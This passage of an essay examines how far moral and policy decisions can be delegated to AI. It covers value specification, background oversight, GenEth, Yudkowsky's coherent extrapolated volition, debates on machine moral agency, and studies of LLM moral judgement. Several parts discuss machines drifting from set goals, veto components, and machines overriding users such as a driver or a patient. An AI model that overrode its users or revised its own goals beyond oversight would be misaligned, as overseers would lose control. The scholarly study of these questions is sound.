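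*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes the same difficulty from a computer scientist's perspective. Many AI systems pursue a goal by maximising a number, but goals in ordinary speech are more abstract. To give such a system the goal "serve humanity", someone would have to express the good of humanity as a measurable quantity. Some branches of AI instead treat a goal as a state of affairs that is either achieved or not, so a machine could aim for *enough* paper clips rather than as many as possible. The council could likewise set a limit of 45 falls a year and have the program provide as much company as it could within that limit. The program would then not sacrifice everything else to safety. But a limit of 40 would rule out different rotas than a limit of 45, so choosing between them is still a choice about what matters.

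The same problem arises when people delegate to one another. A human manager whom the council told to keep residents safe would also have to decide how much company they should give up for safety. She would probably notice the conflict, though, and go back to the council if a great deal was at stake. Designers can try to build a program that does the same, but they first have to recognise which of its calculations involve a conflict of values. So Moor's limit makes better sense as a demand that people who delegate find out which priorities a system applies and settle the important ones themselves. It does not separate decisions about ends, which people keep, from decisions about means, which they can safely give away.

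Even after people settle on values, those values may change inside the machine. Dennis rejects the common argument that a machine that maximises some quantity will never choose to change its goal because it would then do worse at maximising that quantity. Any machine has an imperfect model of the world, so it can change its goal by mistake, and a machine that does not purely maximise might change it deliberately. She describes designs in which a separate component checks proposed actions against ethical rules and vetoes some of them. These designs could keep a system within human values, provided that people can state the values accurately and the system cannot rewrite them.

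### Authority that people can take back

Kuflik's answer to the problem is that people can reasonably defer to a person or machine with greater expertise, as long as they keep "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared to review, at least from time to time, whether the expert is doing what they authorised it to do, and to revoke its authority if it isn't.

This condition fits Moor's driverless cars better than the rule he rejected. It would allow cars that passengers can't override, as long as somebody reviewed the accident figures and could take the cars off the road. It also suits the night rota. The council could let the program set the rota each quarter, then review the falls and talk to the residents at the end of the year, while keeping enough money in the budget to hire nurses again.

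Oversight gets harder over time, though. Kuflik warns that people who rely on programs until they lose touch with the experience behind their design will magnify their own fallibility. After ten years of robots, perhaps nobody at the home would remember what residents used to ask for at three in the morning. The councillors would still hold their annual review, but they would no longer know what was missing from the residents' care.

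Overseers may also stop paying attention. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Goodger summarises a paper on the long-held concern that people become complacent or over-reliant when computers support their decisions. The paper concludes that, special circumstances aside, people should not use algorithmic tools in high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at making them. When a program weighs the risk of falls against the value of company, it is hard to say what "better than human" would mean, because two careful people could disagree about the right trade-off without either being mistaken. The paper's exception is therefore hardest to establish for the decisions that most need an alert overseer.

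### Only where ethicists agree

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists currently lack a consensus about what is right. Where ethicists do agree, a machine can learn a general principle from their judgements about particular cases.

Anderson and Anderson's example is a car that can take control from its driver. They use whole numbers to score how far each option satisfies or violates five duties: to prevent collisions, to stay in lane, to respect the driver's autonomy, to keep to the speed limit, and to prevent imminent harm to persons. Suppose a driver has been drifting in and out of her lane on an empty road. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, and leaving her alone scores the reverse. Taking control is therefore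 ahead by 2 on staying in lane and behind by 2 on autonomy, and the agreed verdict is that the car should take over. If she is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, the agreed verdict is that it should not.

A program called GenEth then looks for a principle that fits all the verdicts. It starts with one under which all options are equally good, and narrows it until it gives no wrong answers in any of the cases. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists must find another difference between the cases or grade the duties more finely. This process is a useful discipline for people as well as a way to train a machine.

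The principle derived from six driving cases depends heavily on which cases were chosen. It favours an option that does better on either staying in lane or preventing harm, regardless of the option's other features. If a driver has to leave her lane to avoid hitting a pedestrian, staying does better on the first count and swerving does better on the second, so the principle treats them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson say that so few cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle, but someone has to notice that a case is missing, ideally before a car encounters it on the road.

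How much of technology policy would this limit leave to machines? Anderson and Anderson expect consensus in many areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems, including driving, search and rescue, and care for the elderly. They think people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat one another. They may be right about much of what the night robot does. For example, few ethicists would let it drag a resident back to bed for going to look out of the window.

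Deciding whether the council should buy the robot is different, because it involves how councillors treat nurses, how families treat their parents, and how much taxpayers owe to people they will never meet. These are all questions about how humans should treat one another. Deciding which weapons to ban or who should bear the risks of a new technology raises similar questions. Ethicists disagree about them, which is partly why they need so much deliberation. So under the consensus limit, machines may apply many settled standards but decide very little of the policy.

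Consensus is also a flawed guide, because everyone who agrees may be wrong. A machine that learned its ethics from cases that a slaveholding society agreed on would have learned to return escaped slaves to their owners. Anderson and Anderson rely on present-day ethicists, who may have blind spots too.

### Asking what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had this worry. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus not long before he was born, and asked what people now accept that will horrify their descendants. He also thought that programmers had no special right to choose values for everyone. A superintelligent machine with a short list of principles could do terrible damage by ignoring everything the list left out. For example, it might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.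 Using Moor's examples of basic values as the list would be no safer.

Yudkowsky therefore proposed to have the machine work out what people would want. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without really helping him.

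A machine that did this for humankind would begin with detailed knowledge of people's minds. It would then predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together." The last condition matters because people change their minds when they are with others. A prediction of what each person would conclude alone would leave out much of how people learn to be kind.

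The machine would also have to estimate how much it could rely on each prediction. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for unpredictability in a person's future wishes and *muddle* for contradictions among them, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened it. He might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and he might not understand some at all.

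Finally, the machine would look for wishes on which people's extrapolated volitions agree. Strong and clear wishes would count for more than weak and muddled ones, so the firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh the vague preference of 60 percent. It would also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine should not fill everyone's life with it, but should perhaps stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the machine should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

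Yudkowsky meant this procedure to be temporary. Its main purpose was to find out what procedure people would want in its place, which might be a different machine or no machine at all. Later in the same paper he doubted even the rules for agreement, because they might make it too hard to replace the first procedure with a better one.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the general strategy "indirect normativity", in which people specify a way of finding the right standard instead of the standard itself. A related but much milder idea appears in Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude. In a passage that the Prindle Institute quotes, the document generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and denies that "good values" means a fixed set of correct ones. It leaves the content of those values partly open, but it does not ask Claude to predict what an idealised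 humanity would want and act on that.

Yudkowsky seems to want to hand machines the one decision that Moor reserved for people, the choice of basic values, but he would deny this. In a message he posted in June 2004, he wrote that the collective volition is not an external thing that the machine tries to satisfy, since the same volition would make the decisions about the machine's own code. On this account people still choose their basic values, and the machine only works out what they choose. But the choice would be made by better informed and kinder versions of people, who don't exist, and someone who predicts what I would decide after a thousand years of reflection still doesn't have my decision.

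Yudkowsky accepts something close to this among humans. He thinks that if someone says they have heard the argument and still disagree, their answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow that person's volition over their protests. This is because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. A machine might not share these faults, but anyone relying on it would first need evidence that it predicts better, which is hard to get for the predictions that matter most.

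Another question is whose volition the machine should extrapolate. Yudkowsky's answer is everyone now alive. Animals and future generations would count only as far as living people would come to care about them. Because strong emotion and settled philosophy add weight to a wish in his scheme, a fanatic might count for more than someone who is unsure. Yudkowsky could reply that the fanatic would soften as he learned more, but that may not be true of every fanatic.

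The choice of idealisation raises a deeper problem. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred became more the person he wished he were, he would lose the hatred and be horrified at his earlier plan, so the plan is not part of his volition. But a man who was proud of his hatred and wished it were stronger would become more dangerous if he became more the person he wished he were. People also disagree about what makes someone wiser. One resident of the nursing home may think it takes prayer and another that it takes science, and a machine that gave each of them more of what the other recommended might arrive at quite different wishes.

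Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to handle such disputes by working out how people would want the machine to extrapolate their wishes. But the machine already needs a method of extrapolation to work that out. He admits that the programmers must choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers, each acceptable by its own standards. If they do, the programmers will have decided a great deal without a further standard to guide them, which was Moor's difficulty with basic values.

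Someone would also have to check the result. Yudkowsky wants the machine to call a programmer or shut down when its predictions become too uncertain, and he says he would trust a design only as far as he had seen it work. The shutdown would not help if the machine assigned high confidence to a wrong prediction. People can check predictions about small questions themselves. If a program predicted that the residents would welcome a robot once they had lived with one, the council could lend them a robot for a month and then ask them. No council could run such a trial on a prediction about what humankind would want after centuries of moral growth. If living people found the answer incomprehensible, they would have no way to tell whether it was a better judgment than their own or a mistake.

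## Can a machine judge morally, or only produce moral verdicts?

A program that plans the night rota might recommend keeping two nurses on every floor because residents with dementia panic when a machine wakes them. An experienced nurse might say the same in identical words. Several philosophers hold that only the nurse has made a moral judgement, while the program has produced a sentence that happens to match one. Their reasons differ, and this matters to the council because some of them would make the program's advice unreliable, while others would leave it as useful as the nurse's.

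Two of the arguments come from *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015), a paper about autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without a person's input at the time. Many objections to such weapons rest on faults that engineers might fix, such as poor sensors, or would count just as much against driverless cars. The three philosophers wanted objections that would hold against any future machine, and hoped these would count more against weapons than against cars.

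### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

One argument turns on codifiability, the claim that someone could write moral judgement down completely as rules or a procedure:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has a long history. John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, would sometimes strike people as wrong when applied mechanically. Suppose the nursing home tells its night staff never to wake a sleeping resident. The rule needs an exception for fires. It also needs one for the resident who would be furious to miss a 2 a.m. call from her grandson in Australia, though a good nurse would wake her without consulting any rule.

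Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and denies that general principles play any part in good moral judgement. But Purves and colleagues point out that people who believe in principles can accept the premise too. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, and thought that when two conflict, a person can only study the situation until he forms a considered opinion about which matters more. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that no one can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions.

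The three philosophers draw on Hubert Dreyfus for the first premise. He doubted that a computer following formal rules could reproduce complex human skills. The premise fits a rule-based program like MYCIN, but it fits systems that learn from examples less well. The makers of a large language model train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous amount of text, including descriptions of nurses, grandsons and late phone calls. They don't enter a rule about waking residents. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare morality with the board game Go, which programs play expertly even though people struggle to state how an expert chooses a move.

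A defender of the argument could answer that a trained system still follows rules, since every step inside it is arithmetic. That is true, but "multiply these two numbers" is not a moral rule, and the answer shows that "codifiable" can mean two things. It might mean that people can state good judgement as principles that anyone could apply mechanically. McDowell's cases then support the second premise, but the first premise is false, because a system that learns doesn't need anyone to state the principles. Alternatively, it might mean that some computation could reproduce good judgement. The first premise is then true of every computer, but McDowell's cases give the second little support, because they show that the codes people draw up run into exceptions, which is poor evidence about a calculation that nobody could draw up. To defend the second premise on this reading, someone would have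 to show that no computation could match what a good nurse does, which is a much larger claim about minds and needs separate arguments.

Purves and colleagues concede that they may be mistaken, but add that if they are right, their conclusion holds for every future machine. That is true, but it doesn't make the conclusion more probable, just as an unproved mathematical conjecture is no more likely to be true because it would, if true, always hold.

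The codifiability argument does leave the council with a practical problem, because if nobody can write down good judgement, nobody can write down a complete standard for checking a machine either. People can read the principle GenEth derived from its driving cases and notice that it mishandles a swerve, but a language model provides no such principle. The councillors could try it on many cases and read the reasons it gives, but it might still get the next case wrong, and they might not notice.

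### Acting for the right reasons

The other argument in the same article allows that a machine's verdicts might all be correct. Its starting point is the tradition of just war theory, which since Augustine has asked about the intentions of those who fight as well as their conduct. Imagine a soldier who enlists because he hates the enemy's race. He obeys the rules of war and kills only people he is permitted to kill. Now imagine a sociopath who keeps to the same rules, although other people's deaths carry no weight with him. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose. Purves and colleagues think that the unease is justified and that it extends to weapons:

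1. There is a serious moral objection to letting anyone or anything decide whom to kill if it cannot act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take something *as* a reason, and machines cannot do this.
3. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill.

They consider the objection serious but not decisive, and accept that using a weapon might be right overall if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They consider a land mine that could tell a soldier from a civilian. It would be better than an ordinary mine because it would spare civilians, but it would also face an objection that the ordinary mine does not, since only the smart mine selects its victims. The example suggests that the objection is sometimes very weak. A civilian who had to cross a field with one kind of mine in it would hope for the smart kind, and would care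 little that it lacked good intentions.

The argument matters less if a machine only gives advice or analyses a problem. Suppose the racist soldier becomes a military lawyer and writes a memorandum arguing that a planned air raid would be unlawful. His superior has reason to check it carefully, since his hatred may have led him to leave something out. But if every step of the reasoning is sound, it is a good memorandum. A commander who finds it convincing can call off the raid out of concern for civilians, and then the commander's reasons are the ones that count. Similarly, councillors can act out of concern for lonely residents even if they rely on an analysis by a program that has no concern for anyone.

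The argument regains some force if the councillors adopt the program's plan without reading it. On the three philosophers' view, nobody has then treated the residents' loneliness as a reason for anything, even if the plan is good. So the argument applies to staffing as well as killing, though less seriously, whenever people carry out a verdict they haven't examined.

*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) extends the worry to ordinary decisions at work. Camilla, an executive, has to dismiss one of two employees, and there is a right choice, though not an obvious one. She can flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or ask an AI system, and she will follow the result. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the system would both pick the right person and give good reasons. Semler argues that Camilla still does something wrong if she uses the system, because she replaces what should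 be a moral action with mere behaviour.

If the assistant had unfairly chosen the employee, Fabiana, to be fired, she could say that he had wronged her and demand an apology. She loses that complaint when a program chooses, because a program can harm her but can no more wrong her than a gust of wind can. She could still object that Camilla used a program, but Semler regards that as a different complaint from having been fired unfairly.

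The complaints may not be so different. If a manager fired someone because of an error in a spreadsheet, the employee would say that he had fired her unfairly, not just that he had chosen his software carelessly. The spokesman in Moor's example, who blamed a computer for the layoffs, was trying to escape this complaint. Semler is more persuasive about what happens to Camilla, who never has to look at two people's records and decide which of them will lose a job. In an extreme case that Semler calls "Moral Shrinking", people hand over all their moral decisions and do little except set up the systems that make those decisions.

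Semler allows exceptions when little is at stake, or when the person affected would rather have a machine decide. The argument would also allow Camilla to use the system if she read its analysis, compared it with the records and made up her own mind. Firing Fabiana would then be Camilla's action, and Fabiana would know to be angry with her.

### Feeling, and having a life

Both arguments about reasons assume that machines can't have the attitudes that acting for a reason requires. Some philosophers explain this by saying that machines feel nothing. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies." In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences. It snatches its hand from a hot stove and may even scream, but nothing hurts. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

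1. To respond to moral reasons, a being must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like.
2. Algorithms have no such sense.
3. Therefore, algorithms cannot respond to moral reasons.

Véliz holds that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of reasons, and that people act well partly because they imagine the pleasure or pain they might cause. In her view, a moral agent must have felt some kinds of pain, but not every kind.

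In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Semler denies the first premise. He asks whether feeling is required for any of the four abilities that a moral agent needs: acting on purpose, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything in particular, and the belief still leads her to pack her passport. Semler adopts Alison Hills's account, on which understanding why an act is wrong means being able to follow an explanation, put it in one's own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. None of this seems to require feeling. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what it is like to be one.

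The octopus example is weaker than it seems, because everyone who condemns hurting octopuses has felt pain. Véliz can reply that they know what suffering is from their own pain and then extend the idea to animals unlike themselves. Semler acknowledges that the argument is not definitive, since the people in the article's examples are all conscious and nobody has ever met a being that understood morality without being conscious. But Semler asks defenders of the first premise to explain what experiencing pain adds if a being already knows that pain is bad, who is in pain and how it affects their lives.

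They could answer that it adds a sense of *how* bad pain is, which a person needs in order to weigh a broken hip against a winter of lonely nights. This is a good answer, but people who have never broken a hip also have to make such comparisons, and they rely largely on listening to those who have. A language model has been trained on a great deal of what such people wrote. People can test whether it can weigh the two sensibly on that basis, and the definition of a moral agent won't settle the question.

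Psychopaths provide some evidence about what happens without fellow feeling. They can often tell what other people feel but don't share the feeling, and many behave badly. The philosopher Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires sharing the feelings of others. Semler replies that psychopaths also have trouble governing their own conduct rationally, which may be the real cause of their bad behavior. Another possibility is that they understand morality perfectly well but don't care about it. Someone like that would be a terrible night nurse, but might still give accurate advice about what a nurse ought to do, provided he had nothing to gain by lying.

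According to Semler's thesis, present AI systems are not moral agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only a minimal grasp of moral reasons, not because they lack consciousness.

Robert Sparrow bases his doubts on the fact that people have lives of their own. He holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. When a widow tells a new resident that the first winter is the worst, her words carry a weight they would lack coming from a program. The same is true of other consolation, and of any remark whose point is that the speaker has been through something, but not of every contribution to a moral discussion. If the staffing plan doesn't account for two deaf residents who won't hear a robot's warning, that is a sound objection whether it comes from a widow,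 a young accountant or a program.

In 2007 Sparrow made a different argument, about weapons. If an autonomous weapon killed a noncombatant by mistake, he argued, nobody could fairly be blamed, neither the commander nor the programmers, so using the weapon would be wrong. Gogoshin (2024), whom Semler cites, argues that the focus on responsibility is a red herring. Formosa and Ryan treat responsibility as a practical problem that law and convention can solve. A dog's owner has to answer for what the dog does, although he doesn't fully control it, and a compulsory tax or insurance scheme could cover the harm that driverless cars do. They admit that this wouldn't satisfy victims who want to see a particular person punished. The difficulty hardly arises for the council's program as long as it only advises, because the councillors who vote for a plan can answer for it.

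### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Whatever machines may be capable of, van Wynsberghe and Robbins think nobody has given a good reason to make them reason morally. They reject all the reasons machine ethicists usually offer and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan answer them point by point. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) does the same, though its eight co-authors disagree among themselves about nearly everything except the value of the research.

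Both replies rely on a distinction from Moor's later work between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine that always pays out the right sum is an *implicit* ethical agent, because its designers have made it act as an honest person would, though it contains no representation of honesty. An *explicit* ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do. Everyone in the dispute wants implicit agents to be safe and reliable, so they disagree only about explicit ones.

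Some machine ethicists say that explicit agents are inevitable now that robots work in hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with the example of Corti, which assists emergency operators without having a moral role. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, co-author Alan Winfield agrees with them that explicit agents are not inevitable, while co-author Fabio Fossa thinks it depends on how much of the task people automate. Corti needs no moral reasoning because the operator supplies it. If a city automated the whole emergency line, the system would also take over the moral side of the operator's job, and its designers could either attend to that side or ignore it.

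Another reason for building moral machines is to stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that safe design already does this, as with the guard on a lawn mower or the sensor in a lift door. They argue that if machine ethicists want only safety, they should stop calling their machines moral. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is often not enough. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm wouldn't pull a drowning person out of a river. A robot that hands out scarce medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. And if a patient refuses her tablets, the safest course would override her wishes.

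Adam Poulsen tries to combine the two aims. In a paper with colleagues, he describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer for herself but takes back control if she is about to hit something. Safety always takes priority over moral choices. That order is sensible for collisions, but it would not help with the tablets, because the patient who refuses them is objecting to that same order.

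Machine ethicists also argue that robots are becoming too complex for their designers to foresee what they will do, so they need to be able to govern themselves. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines operate. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but it can't hurt anyone by playing a board game. Formosa and Ryan think that restrictions can have moral drawbacks too. Driverless cars would be easier to manage on special roads without pedestrians or cyclists, but people everywhere else would still be exposed to human drivers, who Formosa and Ryan think are more dangerous.

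Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the hope that moral machines would win public trust, because they find it inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and then ask people to trust it. Formosa and Ryan partly agree, since a bomb that may decline to explode near a child is harder to predict than one that always explodes, but they conclude that trust doesn't settle the matter either way.

In a story that both sides use to support their case, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car won't start because a breathalyser has detected the alcohol. For van Wynsberghe and Robbins, this shows how hard it is to say what a machine should count as misuse. Formosa and Ryan point out that the breathalyser has no moral reasoning, and that a car able to weigh the danger she was in might have let her drive. They are right that the simple device fails her, but they don't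 explain how a car that made exceptions could tell her apart from a drunk driver who had learned what to say to it.

Perhaps the most ambitious reason for delegating moral decisions to machines is that they could become better moral reasoners than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" presupposes a standard of moral truth, that good judgement may need emotions, and that people who leave moral reasoning to machines may lose the skill. Formosa and Ryan answer the first objection with the example of a car that must either hit a child or swerve into a tree and kill its passenger. A human driver would act on instinct, whereas the car might have time to weigh moral considerations, which they think is better when lives are at stake. But this depends on how the car weighs them, since a car that deliberately favoured people in expensive coats would do worse than a driver who swerved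 at random.

The last reason is that people will learn about morality by trying to build moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because people don't reason by applying ethical theories. Formosa and Ryan mention MedEthEx, an earlier program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. The Andersons say it extracted a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before from experts' judgements. If they are right, the research has taught people something. But it didn't require selling robots, so this reason is compatible with the moratorium.

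In 2019 Winfield called the moratorium premature because the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes, and no company had begun to develop one for sale. He thought that if such machines became practical, they should go to public consultation and then face stricter regulation than other robots. Since then, companies have begun selling language models that discuss moral questions. A model that answers a councillor's question is more like Corti than a robot nurse, but one that carries out tasks unsupervised, and has to decide along the way whose interests come first, is much closer to what van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted to keep off the market.

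### Advising a council and acting alone

Formosa and Ryan make their best case with emergencies. When a car is about to crash, there is no time to consult anyone, so either the car makes the choice or its designers have made it beforehand. A council deciding whether to buy robots has months. Formosa and Ryan accept this difference, and say that when a decision is not urgent, such as how to vote, people may want machines to advise them but not to make the final decision. So someone could agree with all of their replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins and still have no reason to let a program settle the council's policy.

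The objections about right reasons and responsibility also apply mainly to a machine that acts alone, or to people who obey one without thinking. They give the councillors no reason to ignore a good analysis. But the arguments about codifiability and feeling cast doubt on whether the analysis would be good. If a program can't recognise an exception, or can't tell how bad it is to lie awake alone, its advice will be worse, even if people make the final decision. Councillors may catch such mistakes if they know the residents, but probably not if they turned to the program because they didn't.

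An AI representative is harder to classify, because it may have no vote and still speak for a woman with dementia while the council deliberates. If she had said that she would rather risk a fall than have a machine in her bedroom at night, her words would have counted partly because the bedroom and the risk were hers. A program might correctly predict what she would say, but it has no such stake in the decision, so the councillors would have to treat its prediction as evidence about her and not as her own contribution.

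## How good are the moral judgements of current AI systems?

The council would find it harder to test a staffing program than a lifting robot before relying on it. Staff could test the robot by loading a dummy into the sling a hundred times and counting how often it fell out. They couldn't check the program's answers this way, because nobody has a list of correct answers about how many hours of company a prevented fall is worth.

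For standards this fuzzy, Moor advised reading the program's justifications, as doctors could with MYCIN. He also recognised another kind of evidence, an analysis of how the program works inside. He thought evaluators could in principle do without this analysis if the program performed well enough, but that it was useful in practice because a program can perform well in general and still contain hidden bugs.

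A large language model is harder to assess in both ways. It produces a justification the same way it produces any other text, by predicting which words come next, and researchers can only partly trace the calculations behind a verdict. So it may give excellent reasons for a recommendation it reached in some other way.

Ethicists can't simply supply the missing answers, because they disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for medical ethics, which needed one definitive verdict for each training case and so could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. At best, it predicted what its trainer would have said. A test of moral judgement has the same weakness if only one ethicist marks it.

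Researchers have therefore measured substitutes for correctness. They compare a model's verdicts with most people's, ask readers or experts to assess its reasons, or check whether its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. Even someone who denies that a model's verdicts are real judgements can use these results to decide how far to trust the verdicts. But a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

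### Agreement with most people

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a website where anyone could describe a situation and receive a moral verdict. Its makers had collected situations from textbooks, novels and advice columns. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge them, then used those judgements to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples.

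Users soon found Delphi's limits. In an article for the Carnegie Council, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan recall that Delphi called it acceptable to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. It also called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children, though a later version did not. Visitors could easily get it to make racist or pro-genocidal statements, and within days the institute added a disclaimer.

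The potato example shows the flaw in Delphi's method. The workers reasonably disliked violence, and Delphi blended their opinions about similarly worded situations without understanding why violence is usually bad. Allen and Karlan also complain that Delphi's makers dismissed ethical theories as simplistic and tried to learn ethics from people's judgements alone, apparently unaware of two decades of work on why both are needed.

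Later models match common opinion better. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put dilemmas about driverless cars to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like most people, the models broadly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though they tended to be more uncompromising. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to such dilemmas could change when they merely relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold.

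Models gave some of the verdicts in these comparisons only because researchers insisted on an answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* put dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, which occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then told them to choose one of the options anyway.

Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, can also be misleading. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, and a model rates them 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is perfect because the order and the gaps are the same, but the model rates each act four points higher and so condemns acts that people tend to tolerate. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Grizzard and colleagues that found something like this in ChatGPT, whose judgements correlated highly with people's but differed from them consistently and substantially.

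Even perfect agreement with typical opinion would be of limited use to the council, because Tasioulas's warning about crowd-sourced ethics would apply. And if the town is split over the robots, there may be no typical opinion to match.

### Approval from readers

Allen and his colleagues had earlier proposed a "moral Turing test", in which judges try to tell a machine's moral remarks from a person's. A machine might fail this test by being noticeably better than people, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose remarks are morally superior. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on GPT-4.

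In one study, researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong, and selected the best answers. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint, shooting a dog and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 answered the same questions. A final sample of 286 American adults compared the students' answers with GPT-4's in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, and agreed with them more often, but their ratings for compassion did not differ significantly.

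When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 percent of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test and passed the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they seemed better, though participants also mentioned word choice and length.

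The preference was consistent but not large. Each participant compared ten pairs of answers, so their score on each quality could range from −10 (the computer's answer won every comparison) to +10 (the student's answer won every comparison). The median overall score was −1.4, so a typical participant preferred the computer in only one or two more pairs than the student. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer on average, and the title of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

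In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and thought the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people.

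Scientific American quotes the researchers' claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", along with a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to be sceptical of such findings. The claim goes beyond what the researchers measured, which was how much the advice impressed raters recruited online. Those ratings are evidence of expertise only if the raters can recognise good moral advice. If people could do that reliably, the council could vote on the right answer and would have little need for an expert.

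People's ratings of moral advice may not reflect its quality, partly because good advice is sometimes unwelcome. A columnist who tells a reader that she has treated her sister badly may be right and still be rated below a warm, well-organised reply that spares her feelings. People also tend to rate an argument more highly when they already accept its conclusion, and participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study agreed with GPT-4 more often than with the students.

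The ratings are some evidence that people wouldn't find a model's moral advice crude or heartless. They also suggest that councillors couldn't rely on how a recommendation sounds to recognise a bad one. For example, a program's case for cutting the night staff might well sound more thoughtful than any other document in the file.

### The quality of the reasons

To assess reasoning more directly, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, to specify what good reasoning about particular dilemmas would contain. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 scenarios and about 23,000 criteria. A criterion might require a response to mention someone the decision affects, or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. The expert who wrote each criterion gave it a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response scores 100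 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

The criteria are for judging how someone argues, whatever they conclude, which suits a question like the council's. To check that the criteria favoured neither side, experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant.

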